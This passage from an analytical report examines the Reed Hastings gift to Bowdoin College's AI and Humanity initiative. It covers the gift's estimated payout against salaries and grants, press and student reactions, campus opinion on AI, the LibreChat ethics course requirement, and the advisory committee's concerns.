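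Bowdoin College's *Postdoctoral Associate in AI and Humanity* lists pay of $78,000 to $83,000, so two associates would add about $160,000. Grants on the first year's scale would add at most $226,000 for faculty and staff and $24,000 for students. The total is roughly $1.4 million to $1.5 million a year, or about $1.7 million to $1.8 million with benefits, assuming those equal 30 percent of the professors' and associates' pay.

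That is less than the estimated $2.1 million to $2.4 million a year the gift would yield if fully endowed. The gift therefore looks large enough to support the ten professors permanently, with a few hundred thousand dollars a year left for the recent graduates on staff, student stipends, speakers and the new professors' research. That margin will shrink as the professors are promoted, unless the payout grows as fast as their pay.

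In 2025–26, before any of the ten professors had started, grants and postdoctoral salaries totaled at most a little over $400,000, less than a fifth of a full year's estimated payout. Based on these figures, the gift could have supported larger grants in fall 2026 instead of smaller ones, unless much of the money hadn't arrived yet or the college was saving for future salaries.

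## How students, faculty and outsiders responded

The gift got friendly press coverage and almost no public comment from specialists. Opinion at Bowdoin was more mixed, though most of the doubts were about AI rather than Hastings' money.

### The press in March 2025

Most reporters worked from the college's press release, Hastings' interview with The New York Times, or both. In Maine, the Bangor Daily News (2025) and Mainebiz's *Bowdoin College gets record $50M from Netflix co-founder and alum* opened with the record size of the gift, then quoted Hastings and Zaki from the release. GovTech's *Netflix Co-Founder Donates $50M for AI at Bowdoin College* was a syndicated Variety story taken almost entirely from the release. The conservative blog Legal Insurrection excerpted the same story in *Netflix Chairman Gifts $50 Million to Bowdoin College to Study AI* and remarked that AI would eventually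 change nearly everything.

Some national outlets stressed danger. Davis put Hastings' line about the survival of humanity in the headline, and TheWrap's *Netflix’s Reed Hastings Donates $50 Million to Bowdoin College* repeated it. Both left out his remark, in the same New York Times interview, that he was "an extreme techno-optimist" who thought technology was advancing nicely while moral and ethical systems needed "some bolstering". People who read only the retellings would have got a gloomier impression of Hastings.

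The warmest coverage was in the trade press. TechRepublic's *Where Tech Meets the Soul* (2025) called the initiative "a bold step" and credited it, in the present tense, with fostering a mindset that "balances curiosity with caution". The article appeared one day after the announcement, before the initiative had hired anyone.

None of these reporters quoted a critic of the gift, or anyone from outside the college except Hastings. Quiroz-Gutierrez did not add an outside view a year later either. Higher education writers, AI researchers and people who work on AI risk seem to have published almost nothing about it. Anthropic mentioned the gift favorably when Hastings joined its board, but it was not a disinterested party.

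The gift was small next to industry spending on AI, which may partly explain the silence. TheWrap noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned $75 billion of capital spending in 2025, 1,500 times Hastings' gift. Bowdoin also had not committed to research on catastrophic risk, so people who work on it had little to assess, and their silence is weak evidence of approval or disapproval.

### The student newspaper's editorial

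The most detailed public criticism came from students. The Bowdoin Orient's editorial board argued in *The responsibility of the Hastings Initiative* (October 24, 2025) that such a large gift obliges the college to benefit as many people on campus as possible. The board praised the initiative's lectures and the hackathon, which had welcomed beginners, and asked for more events for students who do not usually use AI in their classes.

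The board wanted the college to explain more clearly what the initiative could pay for. The only funding for individuals that the college had publicized so far was its faculty research grants. The board thought student projects run through Student Activities or the McKeen Center, the college's center for public service, deserved similar support. It also asked that every event have a clear connection to AI, because the publicity for more creative events might not make one obvious. It suspected that most people on campus knew the initiative only by name, since the college had advertised its website only in the Campus Digest.

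In its last point, which was less specific, the board asked the college to consider how the gift looks to the public and "the ethics of promoting AI", and to make ethical AI use the standard. The board did not explain what might be wrong with promoting AI or mention that the donor was a director of an AI company. Making ethical use the standard also does not address students who would rather not use AI at all.

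### What changed afterwards

The request for student funding got the clearest response. On February 18, 2026, Chown emailed students about new grants and summer fellowships, according to The Bowdoin Orient's *Student funding opportunities through Hastings Initiative announced* (2026). A committee would review grant applications about every two weeks, and fellows would receive $615 a week and campus housing. Chown said the committee would consider each applicant's motivation, faculty recommendations, the project's viability and its fit with the initiative's priorities, especially Hastings' stated wish to advance Bowdoin's mission of "cultivating wisdom for the common good". It is unclear whether the editorial prompted the new funding.

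The rules on money are also clearer for applicants. Bowdoin College now lists what faculty and staff grants cannot cover and what they can, including training data, computing capacity and student research assistants. Student grants have their own published rules. But without a public budget, students still cannot see how the college divides the money among professors, staff, grants and events. Joe Gaetano, a student ambassador, said in The Bowdoin Orient's *Student ambassadors offer perspectives on AI* (2025) that he hoped to run pop-up stations where students could ask about this. It is unclear whether he did.

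Student clubs have made less progress in working with the initiative. Nate Hintze, the director of student activities, told The Bowdoin Orient in December 2025 that he saw a great opportunity for them to do so, but that the initiative had no money earmarked for clubs. Bowdoin does not seem to have announced any since. The McKeen Center did get funds for Cortico, an AI tool that analyzes recorded conversations, and the leaders of a student trip to Hawai'i on AI and Indigenous communities were discussing support with the advisory committee.

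The board's worry about events was still relevant a year later. Damhof's workshop in October 2026 was titled "How Futures Literate Are You?" One exercise asked participants to imagine that humanity had lost its physical form by 2076. AI came up in the closing discussion, when participants proposed questions for people making big decisions about the future. One participant asked how to ensure that AI improves health and community. Anya Workman, one of the initiative's fellows, told The Bowdoin Orient that the visit fit the year's theme of AI and creativity. That link is reasonable, but a student who saw only the workshop's title would probably have missed it.

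Bowdoin has not directly answered the point about the ethics of promoting AI. The initiative created its Environmental Impact Hub the month after the editorial, and its statement of purpose includes the question of when people should refrain from using AI. Neither the hub nor the statement shows how a program with this donor should distinguish between informing students about AI and promoting it.

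### Opinion on campus

Chown told The Bowdoin Orient that some students and professors are keen to use AI, some would rather avoid it, and others think it does real harm. He said he sympathized with all three groups and would consider it "a real accomplishment" if students paused before opening a chatbot to ask whether the benefit outweighed the harm to themselves and the environment.

Nobody has published figures for the size of these groups. The student ambassadors planned a campus survey on AI use in late 2025, but no results seem to have appeared. The available accounts come from a few people, many of whom work for the initiative or have received its money.

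Andrew Mott and Prathit Kurup, both 2026 graduates, founded the AI Impact Club, which meets weekly to discuss AI news, tools and ethics. In Coughlin's *Beyond the Hype and Fear*, Mott says the prevailing opinion of AI is some mixture of "it's awful", "I hate it" and "I'm scared of it". He wants students to have grounds for their view, whether they hate AI or love it. Both founders were also paid ambassadors, so the club is not fully independent of the initiative, but that role gave Mott little reason to exaggerate how much people dislike AI.

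In *I'm a Writer. Why Do I Work with AI?*, an essay for the college's website, Mott says that friends sometimes call him an "AI henchman", though he does not particularly want to use AI and objects to companies training it on pirated books. He argues that people who distrust AI should stay close enough to watch it. This is a decent case for joining the initiative as a skeptic, and it does not require anyone to use AI.

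Josie Fischman also valued her work on the emissions project but stayed mostly opposed to AI. Eric Gaze, who directs the college's quantitative reasoning program, said some of its tutors did not want to bring AI into the one-to-one contact that many students come to tutoring for.

The Bowdoin Orient had published doubts about AI before the gift. In January 2025 a student argued there that AI's energy use was irresponsible and that students should come up with their own ideas and titles, though one of the writer's syllabi allowed using AI for both. Another opinion piece complained that governments at a global AI summit were competing to offer the least oversight. But students also wanted to study AI. When the gift arrived, the computer science department's AI courses were often oversubscribed, according to the Orient, and the department had decided to teach its core AI class every semester.

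People inside the initiative describe its goal in different ways. Gaetano hoped for a campus where "everyone feels good about using AI". In The Bowdoin Orient's *Hastings fellows navigate AI ethics and usage* (2025), Workman said "we want people to be skeptical" and wanted everyone to know enough to make an informed choice. Workman's aim would let Chown's second and third groups keep their views, while Gaetano's seems to require that they eventually change their minds.

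No professor seems to have publicly opposed the gift by name, but faculty have expressed concerns about AI more generally. In *A Bowdoin Education in the Age of AI*, an essay on the college's website, a literature teacher says he or she thinks that cultivating imagination, curiosity and moral judgment now matters far more than traditional training in skills and knowledge. Another essay there, *AI and Critical Thinking*, discusses research on the risk that students who rely on AI will skip the mental effort that solving complex problems requires. The college is evidently willing to publish doubts about AI. It might be less willing to publish doubts about the donor or the terms of the gift, which professors may be voicing in private.

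Staff raised more practical concerns when the initiative's fellows visited 15 offices and centers in summer 2025. Bowdoin College's *The Hastings Initiative for AI and Humanity Summer 2025 Listening Tour Report* says librarians urgently wanted guidance on using copyrighted material with AI and on keeping AI companies from taking the college's scholarship and collections without permission. The report also recommends that Bowdoin avoid a split between people who see AI as an existential threat and those who see it as inevitable progress.

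### LibreChat and the ethics course

There is little evidence of what Bowdoin students do with AI, and most of it concerns LibreChat, which the college launched in August 2025 with premium models from five companies. Michael Cato, the chief information officer, told professors that he liked being able to try one prompt on several models or have one model refine another's output, The Bowdoin Orient reported.

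Students must complete an online course called *Ethical Considerations*, which has eight interactive chapters, before they can use LibreChat. The course is optional for faculty and staff. Gaze told The Bowdoin Orient that few of the students who came for tutoring reported using LibreChat, and that students did not seem to want to spend time on the course when they could use ChatGPT for free.

This evidence is thin because it comes from students seeking one kind of tutoring during LibreChat's first semester, and Gaze gave no numbers. Use may have grown since, because the career office built LibreChat into its January 2026 program for sophomores, according to a headline on The Bowdoin Orient's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The college does not seem to have published usage figures, which would settle the question.

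If Gaze is right, the requirement partly defeats its own purpose, because students who already use free ChatGPT can skip the ethics course, and those careful enough to take it may need it least. Requiring every student to take the course, including those who don't want LibreChat, would fix this, though students who avoid AI might resent it.

Bowdoin College reports that surveys after the course show "a significant increase in participants' consideration of ethical issues". It does not give the number of students surveyed, the questions, or the size of the increase. It is also unclear whether students answered the same questions before the course. If not, the increase depends on their memory of how they used to think. Students who have just finished an ethics course also know which answer sounds better, and an increase in considering ethical issues does not show that they act differently.

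Even a well-measured improvement would be little evidence of the gift's effect, because the college credits the course to students, faculty and staff from information technology, the library and the tutoring center, working with faculty governance. The initiative's timeline lists one meeting with the library about an ethics module for students.

### The advisory committee's assessment

In spring 2026 the advisory committee's report set out three concerns about AI at Bowdoin, each with a recommendation. The six professors who signed it help run the initiative, which no outside body seems to have evaluated. Their concerns are candid but mostly about the college, and none is about whether the initiative's own grants or events have worked.

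The most serious concern is distrust between students and professors. According to Abel and colleagues, professors worry that students submit work written by AI, and students worry that professors delegate grading and lesson planning to it. The committee recommended that every syllabus state AI's role in the course and how that role supports the course's goals. It also asked the college to develop shared principles for AI in teaching and grading.

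Professors' policies on AI varied widely in fall 2025, and a separate faculty committee on teaching was working on guidance. The syllabus recommendation would let professors keep different policies but require them to give reasons. That should help students who face a different rule in every class, but it would do less to address their suspicion of AI grading unless the syllabus statements also cover how professors use AI.

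The initiative's advisory committee concentrated on research and artistic work in its first year because the teaching committee has its own three-year AI project, funded by the Davis Foundation. This avoids duplication, but Hastings' money has so far mainly funded work outside the dispute that most directly affects students.

The committee's second concern is that scholars lack clear standards for using AI in their own work. Some already use it to analyze information, review papers or draft text, which raises questions about authorship when the college decides on tenure and promotion. The committee recommended that departments define the norms of their disciplines and that the college's committee on appointments, promotion and tenure write formal guidance. Clear standards are fairly urgent for the ten Hastings professors, since many of them will probably use AI in research that the college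 will eventually judge.

The third concern is that the initiative cannot meet the demand for help. The libraries, admissions, human resources and other offices have good reasons to use AI, but the committee wrote that it lacks "both the capacity and the authority" to support them. It recommended that the college assess these offices' needs and expand their funding and training, which would require money beyond the initiative's current programs.
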